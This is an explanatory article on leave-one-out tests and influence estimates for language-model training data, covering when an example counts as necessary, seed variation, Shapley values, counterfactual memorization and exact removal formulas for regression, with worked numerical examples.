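# Whether a language model needed a training example: exact leave-one-out tests and influence estimates

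## Removing one training example from a language model

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. Leave-one-out analysis is the study of whether the model would perform the same if its developers had left out one example. The direct method is to retrain the model without the example and compare the two models. Statisticians were making such comparisons with small regression models by the 1970s. Retraining a modern language model even once is expensive, and doing so for every example is infeasible. Much of the field, usually called training data attribution, therefore consists of methods for estimating the result without retraining.

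A training example is whichever unit the experimenter deletes. Depending on the study, it may be a document, a fixed-length sequence of text, or a prompt paired with a response.

### From a dataset to a model

It helps to treat training as a function. Its inputs are a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples, $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and a random seed $s$. Its output is the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that fix its behaviour:

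$$\theta = A(D, s)$$

The letter $A$ stands for everything else about the set-up, such as the architecture, the learning rate and the number of steps. The seed sets the parameters' starting values and the order of the examples, so training on the same data with a different seed gives a different model.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text $d$ of $T$ tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

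$$L(d;\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the average and a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11, so a lower loss is better. Training lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step, the optimizer takes a small group of examples, called a minibatch, and computes the gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter. It then adjusts the parameters slightly in a direction that reduces the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Many influence estimates need the Hessian or a substitute for it.

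Finally, the test needs a measure of the model's performance on a test input or set of inputs, called the query $q$. The usual measure is the loss on $q$, because it reflects changes too small to turn a right answer into a wrong one, but accuracy or any other single number would also work.

### The leave-one-out effect

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, define the leave-one-out effect of example $z_i$ on a query as the loss without the example minus the loss with it:

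$$\Delta_i(q) = L\big(q; A(D \setminus z_i, s)\big) - L\big(q; A(D, s)\big)$$

A positive value means the example helped. If the loss on the query is 2.00 for the full model and 2.05 for the model that never trained on $z_i$, the effect is +0.05. A negative value means the model would have done better without the example, as can happen when it is mislabelled. For a score where higher is better, such as accuracy, the subtraction is reversed so that a positive value still means the example helped. The experimenter has to state how large the effect must be for the example to count as necessary.

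A second notation makes the deletion easier to analyse. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each example a data weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta_t$ and minibatch $B_t$, one step is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla \ell(z_i; \theta_t)$$

An example with weight 1 counts as normal, and one with weight 0 drops out of the sum. A vector of ones represents the full dataset. Deleting example $i$ means changing $w_i$ from 1 to 0 and leaving every other weight unchanged.

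Removing an example changes its weight from 1 to 0, but many influence estimates are based on a very small change. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), for instance, uses the response of a query to an infinitesimal change in a weight. Even when this derivative is exact, it can mispredict the effect of deletion, because the response may not stay proportional to the change in weight as the weight falls to 0.

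The update rule also explains why subtracting the example's own gradient from the finished model does not produce the model trained without it. Under the same seed, the runs with and without the example are identical until the step where it first appears. After that step their parameters differ slightly, so each later minibatch's gradient is computed at slightly different parameters in the two runs, and the gap may shrink or grow until training ends.

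Training a model "without" an example can mean different things. Setting the example's weight to 0 leaves one minibatch an example short and keeps everything else in place, whereas deleting a document from the file and reshuffling changes the order of all the others. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, instead swapped documents in at chosen positions when they re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both runs therefore processed the same number of tokens. This kind of experiment compares a document with the text it replaced rather than with no document at all.

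If the model is retrained with a new seed, the difference in loss combines the effect of the missing example with ordinary variation between runs. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that no function of the data can predict that variation. Fixing the starting parameters, the data order and all other randomness removes it. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) does the same, so that the output depends only on the data weights. With the randomness fixed, the difference in loss is the fixed-run effect, which describes one particular model. Averaging over many seeds gives the seed-averaged effect, which describes the training procedure and can differ from the fixed-run effect in size and even in sign.

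### The cost of n + 1 trainings

Testing one suspect example requires training the model twice, or once if the original model is available and its training run is reproducible. Usually, though, nobody knows which example to suspect. Measuring the effect of every example in a dataset of $n$ examples requires $n + 1$ training runs, one on the full dataset and one with each example left out. These runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that anyone who keeps all the resulting models can evaluate a new query just by running it through them.

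Neither saving helps much at scale. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. Measuring the effect of each document would take about 3.2 billion trainings of a 32-billion-parameter model. Seed noise increases that number. Estimating one example's seed-averaged effect with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes a number of trainings that grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, so ten times the precision requires about a hundred times as many runs. Doing this for all $n$ examples in the dataset multiplies the number of runs by $n$.

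Researchers use estimates because retraining is expensive, but the same expense makes the estimates hard to check. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat an attribution as a prediction that a model will no longer show some behaviour if it trains without the examples in question. They write that verifying this by retraining is prohibitively expensive for large models, so the field lacks a reliable way to evaluate its algorithms.

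The complaint about how much computation leave-one-out tests take is older than neural language models. Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, credits the method to Lachenbruch and Mickey, who introduced it in 1968 for a different purpose, to estimate how often a classifier will err on new cases. A classifier's error rate on its own training cases is usually too low, because it was built from them. Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, simulated this with 14 training cases at a time and found that the average true error rate was 1.36 times the average rate on the training cases. The leave-one-out method drops a case, rebuilds the classifier from the rest, tests it on the dropped case, and repeats this for every case. It reports the average error over all the dropped cases, not a separate result for each. Hjort noted that building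 so many classifiers is laborious, and that algebraic shortcuts often avoid the work.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed measuring each data point's influence by deleting it, refitting the regression and seeing how far the estimated coefficients move. He gave a formula that does this for all n points with one regression instead of n + 1. In one example, he modeled employment using annual economic data from 1947 to 1962. The model fit 1956 worst, relative to the expected scatter, but removing 1951 changed the coefficients much more, moving them to the edge of their 35% confidence region. How badly a model fits an example can therefore be a poor guide to how much the model would change without it.

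Cook measured changes in the coefficients themselves. Researchers studying a language model are nearly always interested in its outputs instead, since parameters can change without much change in what the model writes. Cook and Weisberg named the practice case deletion diagnostics in *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). Hammoudeh and Lowd date leave-one-out influence to that book, though Cook's 1977 note already contains the idea.

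In 2017, Koh and Liang applied influence functions to neural networks. An influence function is a tool from 1970s statistics that uses a derivative to predict the effect of removing an example. *Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024) describes how Koh and Liang approximated the Hessian and worked around the theory's assumption of a simple bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks lack. Koh and Liang used the method for practical tasks such as finding mislabelled training examples. A method can succeed at such tasks and still predict the effects of retraining poorly.

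### Resemblance, membership and prompts

A training document can resemble a model's output without the model having needed it. OLMoTrace, the tool that Liu and colleagues built for the OLMo models, highlights stretches of a response that occur word for word in the training data and retrieves up to ten document snippets for each, typically in under five seconds. For a sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair, it found ten. The matches are useful for checking facts, but if ten documents contain the same words, the model probably didn't need any particular one of them. Liu and colleagues assume, as a rule of thumb, that overlapping text is likely to be influential, but they warn users not to read a match as a cause of the output.

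A model may not need a particular document to learn a fact, even if the document states the fact plainly. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3.5-4B model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and scored attribution methods by whether they ranked the documents teaching a fact above the rest. BM25, a keyword-matching score that doesn't use the model, did well throughout because distinctive words linked the queries to the right documents. Some of the datasets had fifty documents per fact. A perfect ranking would put all fifty first, but deleting any one of them would leave forty-nine that teach the same fact. *Rewriting History* (2025) removed documents relevant to a fact from pretraining data, choosing them by shared terms or by text retrieval. Removal consistently suppressed learning but did not always prevent it.

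A membership test uses a trained model to infer whether a given text was in its training set, but a text can be in the set and have hardly any effect on the model. Banaei and colleagues assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair for training. The Allen Institute's own run, with the same seed and otherwise the same data, served as the counterfactual. Training once on a previously unseen document raised its log-probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token relative to its held-out partner, or about 2% more probability for each token. Even with the counterfactual model, their main test identified only 3.8% of the members at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. A standardized score with a separate threshold for each type of source raised this to 31.4%.

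Thousands of documents changed at once and affected one another, so these results are not leave-one-out effects for single documents. The arXiv papers that were never used in training gained 0.0421 nats per token between the two runs, while the inserted arXiv papers gained only 0.0232 over their partners.

A model can also reproduce text that has no exact copy in its training set. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with the GPT-2 architecture and collected 50-token sequences that a model could finish exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences, so the exact copies of those were not necessary. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments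 accounted for many of these completions, and others only required continuing a pattern, such as counting. When the researchers deleted partial matches as well, the share fell to about 1%.

"Leave-one-out" also refers to a test that involves no training. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) remove one passage from the prompt, such as a document supplied by a search system, and measure how far the log-probability of the model's original response falls. The score is calculated in the same way as in the training version, so a positive score again means that the passage helped, and testing $|C|$ passages takes $|C| + 1$ runs. But each run is a single pass through a model whose parameters stay fixed, and shortcuts such as caching and smaller stand-in models can reduce the computation more than 300-fold. A passage may score near zero in this test because the model had already learned its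 contents in training, while a passage vital to the answer may resemble nothing in the training documents.

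## When a training example counts as necessary

A training example is necessary for a model's performance if the model meets a stated standard with the example and would miss it without. The claim has to name a query $q$, a score $P$ on which higher is better, and a threshold $\tau$. Example $z_i$ is then necessary if

$$P\big(q; A(D, s)\big) \ \ge\ \tau\ >\ P\big(q; A(D \setminus z_i, s)\big)$$

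Necessity is a yes-or-no property, whereas the leave-one-out effect is an amount. An example is necessary if its effect is larger than the margin by which the full-data model exceeds the threshold. Suppose a model scores 0.81 on a test with a pass mark of 0.80. An example that raises the score by 0.02 is necessary, because without it the model scores 0.79. If the model had scored 0.90, even an example that raises the score by 0.08 would not be necessary, because the model would still score 0.82 without it.

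Several examples can each be necessary for a model to meet the same threshold, so a necessary example need not be the main source of the model's performance. If the model trained on all the data misses the threshold, no example is necessary for meeting it, even if removing one would greatly lower the score.

### The measure and the moment

Whether a training example counts as necessary can depend on the measure used. Suppose that, on a question with two possible answers, deleting an example lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.51 to 0.49. The loss rises by only 0.04 nats, but the model now picks the wrong answer. On another question, deleting a different example lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.60. The loss rises by 0.50 nats, but the model still picks the right answer. Only the first example was necessary for a correct answer, although deleting the second raised the loss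 far more. On a benchmark of 1,000 such questions, one lost answer lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, and a newly correct answer on another question can cancel that change.

Whether an example counts as necessary can also depend on when the experimenter measures. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each from scratch, using eight seeds for each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200 of 9,536 with a fixed row containing a 194-token passage: fluent prose about a real person, fluent prose about an invented person, or random characters. The fourth condition kept the original row. The study therefore tests the effect of replacing one row of a batch, rather than deleting it.

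Fifty steps later, the models that had trained on a fluent passage predicted it better than the models that had trained on the other fluent passage. The advantage was 0.039 nats for the invented person and 0.044 for the real one, and it appeared in all eight seeds. At the end of training the researchers detected no advantage for either. For the invented person this is good evidence that the effect had shrunk, since the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.025 nats. For the real person an effect had to be 0.079 nats to have the same chance of detection, so the original advantage of 0.044 could have remained undetected.

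The weights, by contrast, moved further apart as training went on. In the runs with the invented person, the average distance between a model's weights and those of its same-seed twin grew from 1.38 at fifty steps after the swap to 236.9 at the end. Averaged over all three kinds of passage, the final distance was 44% of the distance between two models with different seeds. Speck and Shepard also measured how far the loss rises along a straight line between two models' weights, a rough test of whether the models have settled on different solutions. The rise between a model with a swapped row and its twin was only 3% of the rise between models with different seeds. A large change in the weights is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the example for anything it does.

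### One run or many

The definition above contains the seed $s$, so it concerns one training run and its fixed-run effect, $\Delta_i(q, s)$. The seed-averaged effect is the mean of this over seeds:

$$\bar{\Delta}_i(q) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\Delta_i(q, s)\big]$$

Whether a released model would have given a certain answer without a certain document is a question about one training run, with its randomness held fixed. Developers deciding whether to keep the document for the next model need the average effect across training runs, because nobody knows the next run's randomness in advance.

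However, removing an example can make some runs fail even when the average score doesn't change. Suppose every run on the full data scores 0.80 and the threshold is 0.75. Without the example, half the runs score 0.70 and half score 0.90. The seed-averaged effect is zero, but half the runs now fail. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case in a small regression problem. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

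For a training procedure, then, it makes more sense to ask how much the deletion changes the probability of passing. A score that Feldman proposed in 2020 does this for classifiers, with the training example itself as the query. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give it as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus z_i)}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

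where $x_i$ is the example's input, $y_i$ its label, and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. A score near 1 means that almost every run with the example gets it right and almost every run without it gets it wrong. Their illustration is a picture of a cat that somebody has labelled "chair". A model can learn that odd label from the picture itself, but no model would guess it from the rest of the data. Replacing $x_i$ and $y_i$ with another input and its label turns the score into a measure of what one example does for a different query.

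Seed-averaged effects are hard to measure because one example usually changes a model much less than a new seed does. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this to defend influence estimates that agree poorly with leave-one-out retraining. They argue that the retraining results are "just noisy", and that it takes many runs to detect the small shift the estimates are meant to predict. This defence works when the compared runs use different randomness. When the randomness is fixed, that noise is absent, so an estimate that doesn't match the measured difference is wrong about the effect in that run, even if it predicts the average well.

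### The unit deleted and the data that remain

Whether a training example is necessary depends on what else is in the training set. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of shapes from which they delete two circles and a star. The retrained model still recognizes the two circles because it has learned from the remaining circles, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars are left. If the dataset had contained few other circles, the model could have gotten the deleted circles wrong too.

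They use this to separate two aims that researchers have called unlearning: undoing the effect of training on particular examples, and removing a whole behaviour. The right comparison for the first is a model retrained without those examples, and for the second, a model retrained without anything that teaches the behaviour. A model that keeps a behaviour after a few examples are removed has failed only by the second standard.

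The same issue arises when deciding what counts as one piece of text. In the verbatim-completion experiments of Liu and colleagues, the retrained models could still finish many sequences after losing the exact copies, but very few after the strictest filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence. Completing many of the sequences therefore required the wider set of overlapping texts but not the exact copies. The experiments deleted many thousands of sequences at once, so they do not show the effect of removing any single one.

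In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment as part of a larger training run, in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none of them had appeared word for word in its training data.

In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to measure how much a single similar example can make up for a deleted one. Their model was not a language model but a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The synthetic data consisted of 90 families of similar points plus 160 isolated points. The researchers deleted one member of a family, refitted the model, and divided its squared error on the deleted point by the original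 model's error on test data.

When each family had one member, so that deleting it left no relatives, the median over 300 simulated datasets was 0.326. When each had two, deletion left one relative, and the median was 0.041, about an eighth as large. With families of sixteen, it fell only a little further, to 0.020. Some of the improvement may come from the larger dataset, because all 90 families grew together and the first step alone raised the total from 250 points to 340. But deleted isolated points, which never had close relatives, remained harder to predict than deleted family members throughout.

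A model can predict a deleted example well even when the deletion changed its prediction substantially. Polat and colleagues also fitted two ridge models to real data on crystal structures and deleted the same 200 structures, one at a time, from each. The model with more features and a weaker penalty predicted the deleted structures better after refitting, with a median squared error of 0.0118 against 0.0324. But its predictions for them changed about three times as much, by a median of 0.0152 electronvolts per atom against 0.0050. With an error threshold of 0.02, the typical structure would count as unnecessary only for the model whose predictions changed more.

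### Two copies and one distinct example

An invented case with three training examples separates several things that people might mean by an example's importance. A and A′ are identical, and B teaches something else. The model's accuracy depends on which of them it trains on:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| A, A′ or both | 0.70 |
| B alone | 0.40 |
| B and at least one copy | 0.90 |

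Deleting either A or its copy A′ leaves accuracy at 0.90 because the other copy remains, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Deleting only B lowers accuracy to 0.70, an effect of 0.20. Deleting both A and A′ lowers it to 0.40, a loss of 0.50. Someone who tested only one example at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the model could do without the duplicated data, which contribute the most to its accuracy.

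With a threshold of 0.80, B is necessary and neither copy is, though the two copies are jointly necessary. With a threshold of 0.70, no single example is necessary, but removing both copies still makes the model fail. With a threshold of 0.40, the two copies together are also unnecessary, because B alone is enough.

A set of examples is sufficient if a model trained on that set alone meets the threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, A is sufficient but not necessary, while at 0.80, B is necessary but not sufficient. Training a model on A alone and getting 0.70 would show that A is enough to reach that score, but not that the full-data model needed A to reach it.

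Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same distinction to separate influence analysis from the search for coresets, which are small subsets that can replace a whole dataset. A coreset is a sufficient set, so methods for building one often pick one of several equally useful points and skip the others. Most influence methods look for points whose removal would hurt the model's performance even with the rest of the data in place.

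A contributes nothing when A′ is present and 0.50 when it is absent. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, takes both situations into account. It averages an example's contribution over all the sets of other examples that the model might have trained on. If $v(S)$ is the accuracy after training on the set $S$, the Shapley value of example $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus z_i} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ v(S \cup z_i) - v(S) \big]$$

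The binomial coefficient counts the sets of each size, so dividing by it gives every size the same total weight. Adding the examples one at a time in random order and averaging what each one adds gives the same result. A comes before A′ in half of the orders and adds 0.50, and in the other half it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25. A′ has the same value. B always adds 0.20, so its value is 0.20.

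| Quantity | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | A: 0, A′: 0, B: 0.20 | How much accuracy would the full-data model lose without this one example? |
| Group removal | A and A′ together: 0.50 | How much would it lose without either copy? |
| Shapley value | A: 0.25, A′: 0.25, B: 0.20 | How should the examples share the credit for the whole gain over no data? |

Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to training data in *Data Shapley* (2019), which rejects leave-one-out as an unfair way to value data. According to *Data Banzhaf* (2022), only the Shapley value satisfies a particular set of four axioms. Hammoudeh and Lowd say leave-one-out satisfies three of them: an example that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable examples get equal values, and if two performance measures are added together, so are the values. The fourth axiom, efficiency, requires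 the values to add up to the total gain. In the example, performance rises from 0.20 with no data to 0.90 with all of it, a total gain of 0.70. The Shapley values add up to that gain, while the leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.20.

Dividing credit fairly is a different task from finding out which examples the model needed. The Shapley values rank both copies above B, the only example whose deletion would lower accuracy. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) argues that equal division among copies can also be unfair, because someone who duplicates another person's dataset and contributes the duplicate gets half the credit without adding anything new. In the example, adding A′ reduces A's Shapley value from 0.50 to 0.25, with the other 0.25 going to A′, and reduces A's leave-one-out effect from 0.50 to 0.

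Computing Shapley values exactly is even less practical than leave-one-out, because the formula uses every subset of the data, and $n$ examples have $2^n$ subsets.

### Counterfactual memorization

Training on random subsets is a cheaper way to average over different surroundings. In 2023, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman's score to language models in this way. For a document $x$ and a performance measure $M$, they defined

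$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

where $S$ is a random subset of the training documents. The first term is the average performance on $x$ of models that trained on it, and the second is the average for models that did not. The measure was the share of the document's tokens that the model predicted correctly from the text before them.

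For each of three datasets, drawn from news sites, the wider web and Wikipedia, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters. Each model trained on a random quarter of roughly 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. Every model therefore contributes to the score of every document. They had also considered training pairs of models that differ in a single document, but this would have required a separate pair for each document, and they judged that the randomness of training would hide the effect.

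The highest scores went to unusual text, such as tables, documents in several languages and passages in capital letters. One news item in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that weren't. Reports of specific events tended to score in the middle or above. Two stock-market notices written from the same template, with different company names and prices, scored about 0.04.

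About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate, and among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). The hardest documents also scored low, because the models predicted them poorly even after training on them, so a low score did not always indicate redundancy.

The researchers also used the formula with a second document as the query. For most test documents, no single training document made a noticeable difference. The strongest effect they report, 0.378, was between a training article and a test article with identical text.

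These figures come from small models that passed over their data 60 times, far more often than is usual in large-scale training, and the scores grew with the number of passes. They also do not measure the effect of deleting a document from the full dataset. In the case of A, A′ and B, suppose each example enters a training subset independently with probability $r$. The average contribution of A to accuracy is then

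$$0.50 \times (1 - r)$$

because A matters only when A′ is missing. With random quarters of the data, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this is 0.375. With random halves it is 0.25, and with the full dataset it is 0. Averaging over all values of $r$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, 0.25. The contribution of B is 0.20 throughout. A document can therefore score well on random subsets even though the full-data model does not need it, and the risk is greater when the subsets are small.

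*TRAP* (2026) still uses the measure but compares just two models, one trained on each half of a dataset. It shows that the difference in the probability they give to a text is an unbiased estimate of the effect of including that text when the inclusion rate is one half. "Unbiased" means that the errors would cancel out over many random splits and training runs, but a single estimate can be far off because the two models also differ in all the other documents they were trained on.

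Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested how near-duplicates affect the score. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were in groups of five that shared a question: one record had the real answer, and the other four each had a version of it with one token changed. Training on a unique record lowered the loss on that record by an average of 1.410, compared with 0.495 for a record with near-duplicates.

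The models were nevertheless much better at reproducing answers that had near-duplicates. On BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1, their output scored 0.363 against the real answer for records with near-duplicates and 0.070 for unique records. The near-duplicates also had almost as much influence as the record itself. The most influential training record had on average about nine times the effect of the runner-up for a unique record, but only 1.3 times for a record with near-duplicates.

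## Exact removal effects from formulas and proved bounds

The experiments described so far measured the effect of removing examples by retraining the model without them. Linear regression doesn't require retraining, because a formula gives the exact parameters the model would have had if any one example had been left out.

Linear regression predicts a label $y_i$ from an input vector $x_i$ as $x_i^\top \theta$, and least squares chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of squared errors. With the inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$, the solution is

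$$\hat\theta = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The effect of deleting example $i$ depends on its residual and its leverage. The residual, $e_i = y_i - x_i^\top \hat\theta$, is the full-data model's error on the example. The leverage, $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$, is how far the model's prediction for the example would move if its label rose by 1. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and is high for inputs unlike the rest of the data.

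Deleting the example subtracts $x_i x_i^\top$ from $X^\top X$ and $x_i y_i$ from $X^\top y$. The expensive part would be inverting the new matrix, but the Sherman–Morrison identity obtains the new inverse from the old one. Writing $G$ for $X^\top X$,

$$(G - x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} = G^{-1} + \frac{G^{-1} x_i x_i^\top G^{-1}}{1 - h_i}$$

Multiplying this by $X^\top y - x_i y_i$ gives the parameters without example $i$. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

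$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-i} = \frac{G^{-1} x_i \, e_i}{1 - h_i}$$

With this formula, Cook could measure the effect of every data point from a single regression. Multiplying both sides by a query's input $x_q^\top$ gives the change in the prediction for that query. Least squares has only one solution when $X^\top X$ is invertible, so the result doesn't depend on a random seed, and the fixed-run and seed-averaged effects are the same.

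### A worked case with three points

Suppose the model is $y = \theta x$ and the data are (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4). Then $X^\top X = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6$ and $X^\top y = 1 + 1 + 8 = 10$, so $\hat\theta = 1.667$. Without the third point, the other two fit $\theta = 1$ perfectly, so deleting it changes the parameter by 0.667. The formula agrees. The third point has a residual of 4 − 3.333 = 0.667 and a leverage of 4/6 = 0.667, and

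$$\frac{2 \times 0.667 / 6}{1 - 0.667} = 0.667$$

An influence function replaces the exact effect of removing a point with the derivative with respect to that point's data weight. For least squares, this derivative is the exact removal formula without the division by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ is the point's leverage.

| Deleted point | Residual | Leverage | Influence estimate | Exact change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
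| (1, 1), either copy | −0.667 | 0.167 | −0.111 | −0.133 |
| (2, 4) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.667 |

Each change is the parameter from the full fit minus the parameter from the refit. All three residuals are the same size, yet deleting the third point moves the parameter five times as far as deleting either of the others. The influence estimate is 83% of the exact effect for the first point but only 33% for the third.

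The data weight shows where the rest goes. If the third point has weight $w$, the fit is

$$\hat\theta(w) = \frac{2 + 8w}{2 + 4w}, \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dw} = \frac{8}{(2 + 4w)^2}$$

At $w = 1$ the slope is 0.222, which is the influence estimate. The slope rises to 2 at $w = 0$, nine times as large, so the estimate is much smaller than the full change.

An influence estimate can give the wrong answer about whether a training example was necessary. Suppose the model has to predict the label 4 at $x = 2$ with an error of at most 1.5. The full-data model passes with an error of 0.667. Without the third point, the model predicts 2, an error of 2, so it fails and the point is necessary. The influence estimate puts the new parameter at 1.444 and the new error at 1.11, which wrongly implies that the model would still pass.

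In least squares, the influence estimate is always $1 - h_i$ times the true change. High leverage makes deletion more disruptive for a given residual, and it also makes the estimate miss more of the disruption. The first-order estimate is therefore worst for the examples most likely to be necessary. (Some high-leverage examples are harmless to delete: if the other data already predict the example's label perfectly, its residual is zero and the fit stays where it was.)

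If a dataset contains $m$ identical copies of an example, each has a leverage of at most $1/m$, so the estimate is accurate for heavily duplicated examples, which are rarely necessary. The leverages of all $n$ examples sum to the number of parameters $p$, so the average is $p/n$. The missing division hardly matters with a thousand examples per parameter, but with two, the average leverage is 0.5.

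A single bad example can also move the parameters of a least-squares fit arbitrarily far, which Hammoudeh and Lowd describe as a breakdown point of 0. If the third label were 400 instead of 4, the full fit would be 133.7, and the fit without that example would still be 1. Minimizing the median squared error instead of the mean raises the breakdown point to 50%.

### One Newton step

The penalty in ridge regression adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $X^\top X$. The deletion formula stays exact if the penalty stays the same after the deletion and the leverage is computed from the penalized matrix. In the three-point case, $\lambda = 6$ halves the third point's leverage to 0.333. Deleting the point now changes the parameter by 0.583, and the influence estimate is 0.389, two thirds of the actual change.

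Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label, has no formula for its solution. Newton's method finds it in steps. Each step approximates the loss by a quadratic, using the gradient and the Hessian at the current parameters, and jumps to the quadratic's minimum. To estimate the effect of deletion, one can take a single step from the full-data parameters on the loss of the remaining data:

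$$\hat\theta_{-i} \approx \hat\theta + H_{-i}^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_i; \hat\theta)$$

Here $H_{-i}$ is the Hessian without example $i$. The full-data gradient is zero at $\hat\theta$, so the gradient of the remaining data is minus that of the deleted example, which explains the plus sign. An influence function uses the full Hessian $H$, so it ignores the change in curvature from removing the example. For squared error, the quadratic approximation equals the loss, so one step gives the refitted parameters exactly.

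In logistic regression, each example adds $\hat y_i (1 - \hat y_i) x_i x_i^\top$ to the Hessian, where $\hat y_i$ is its predicted probability. The Sherman–Morrison identity applies again, and the Newton step is the influence estimate divided by $1 - h_i$, with

$$h_i = \hat y_i (1 - \hat y_i) \, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$$

The step is no longer exact, because the Hessian depends on the predicted probabilities, which change as the parameters move. Suppose, for example, that a classifier ignores its input and always predicts the same probability of a positive label. Trained on eight positive and two negative examples, it predicts 0.80. Its one parameter is the log-odds, ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386. After one negative example is deleted, it should predict 8/9.

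| Method | Change in log-odds | New predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | 0.500 | 0.868 |
| One Newton step | 0.556 | 0.875 |
| Two Newton steps | 0.686 | 0.888 |
| Refitting | 0.693 | 0.889 |

One step recovers only part of what the influence estimate missed, since with ten examples a single deletion changes the loss a lot. Larger datasets are kinder. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error via approximate leave-one-out*, proved a bound on the error of one Newton step when the numbers of examples and parameters grow in proportion. With high probability, the worst error over all $n$ deletions is at most

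$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{p}}$$

For ridge, logistic and several other regressions, $C$ grows no faster than a power of $\log n$, so the bound shrinks as the problem gets larger. The bound covers only the model's linear output $x_i^\top \hat\theta_{-i}$ for the deleted example, so other queries would need a separate argument. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs, a smooth loss and penalty, and a curvature of at least $\nu$ everywhere on the line between the two solutions. $C$ contains a factor of $1/\nu^3$, so the guarantee becomes weak when the loss is nearly flat. In the paper's experiments, the approximation also became less accurate when the penalty was very small, especially with more parameters than examples.

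On recordings of a rat's neurons, with 3,133 observations and 10,000 parameters, the approximation took 7 seconds, while leaving out each observation in turn took 60,428 seconds, or almost 17 hours.

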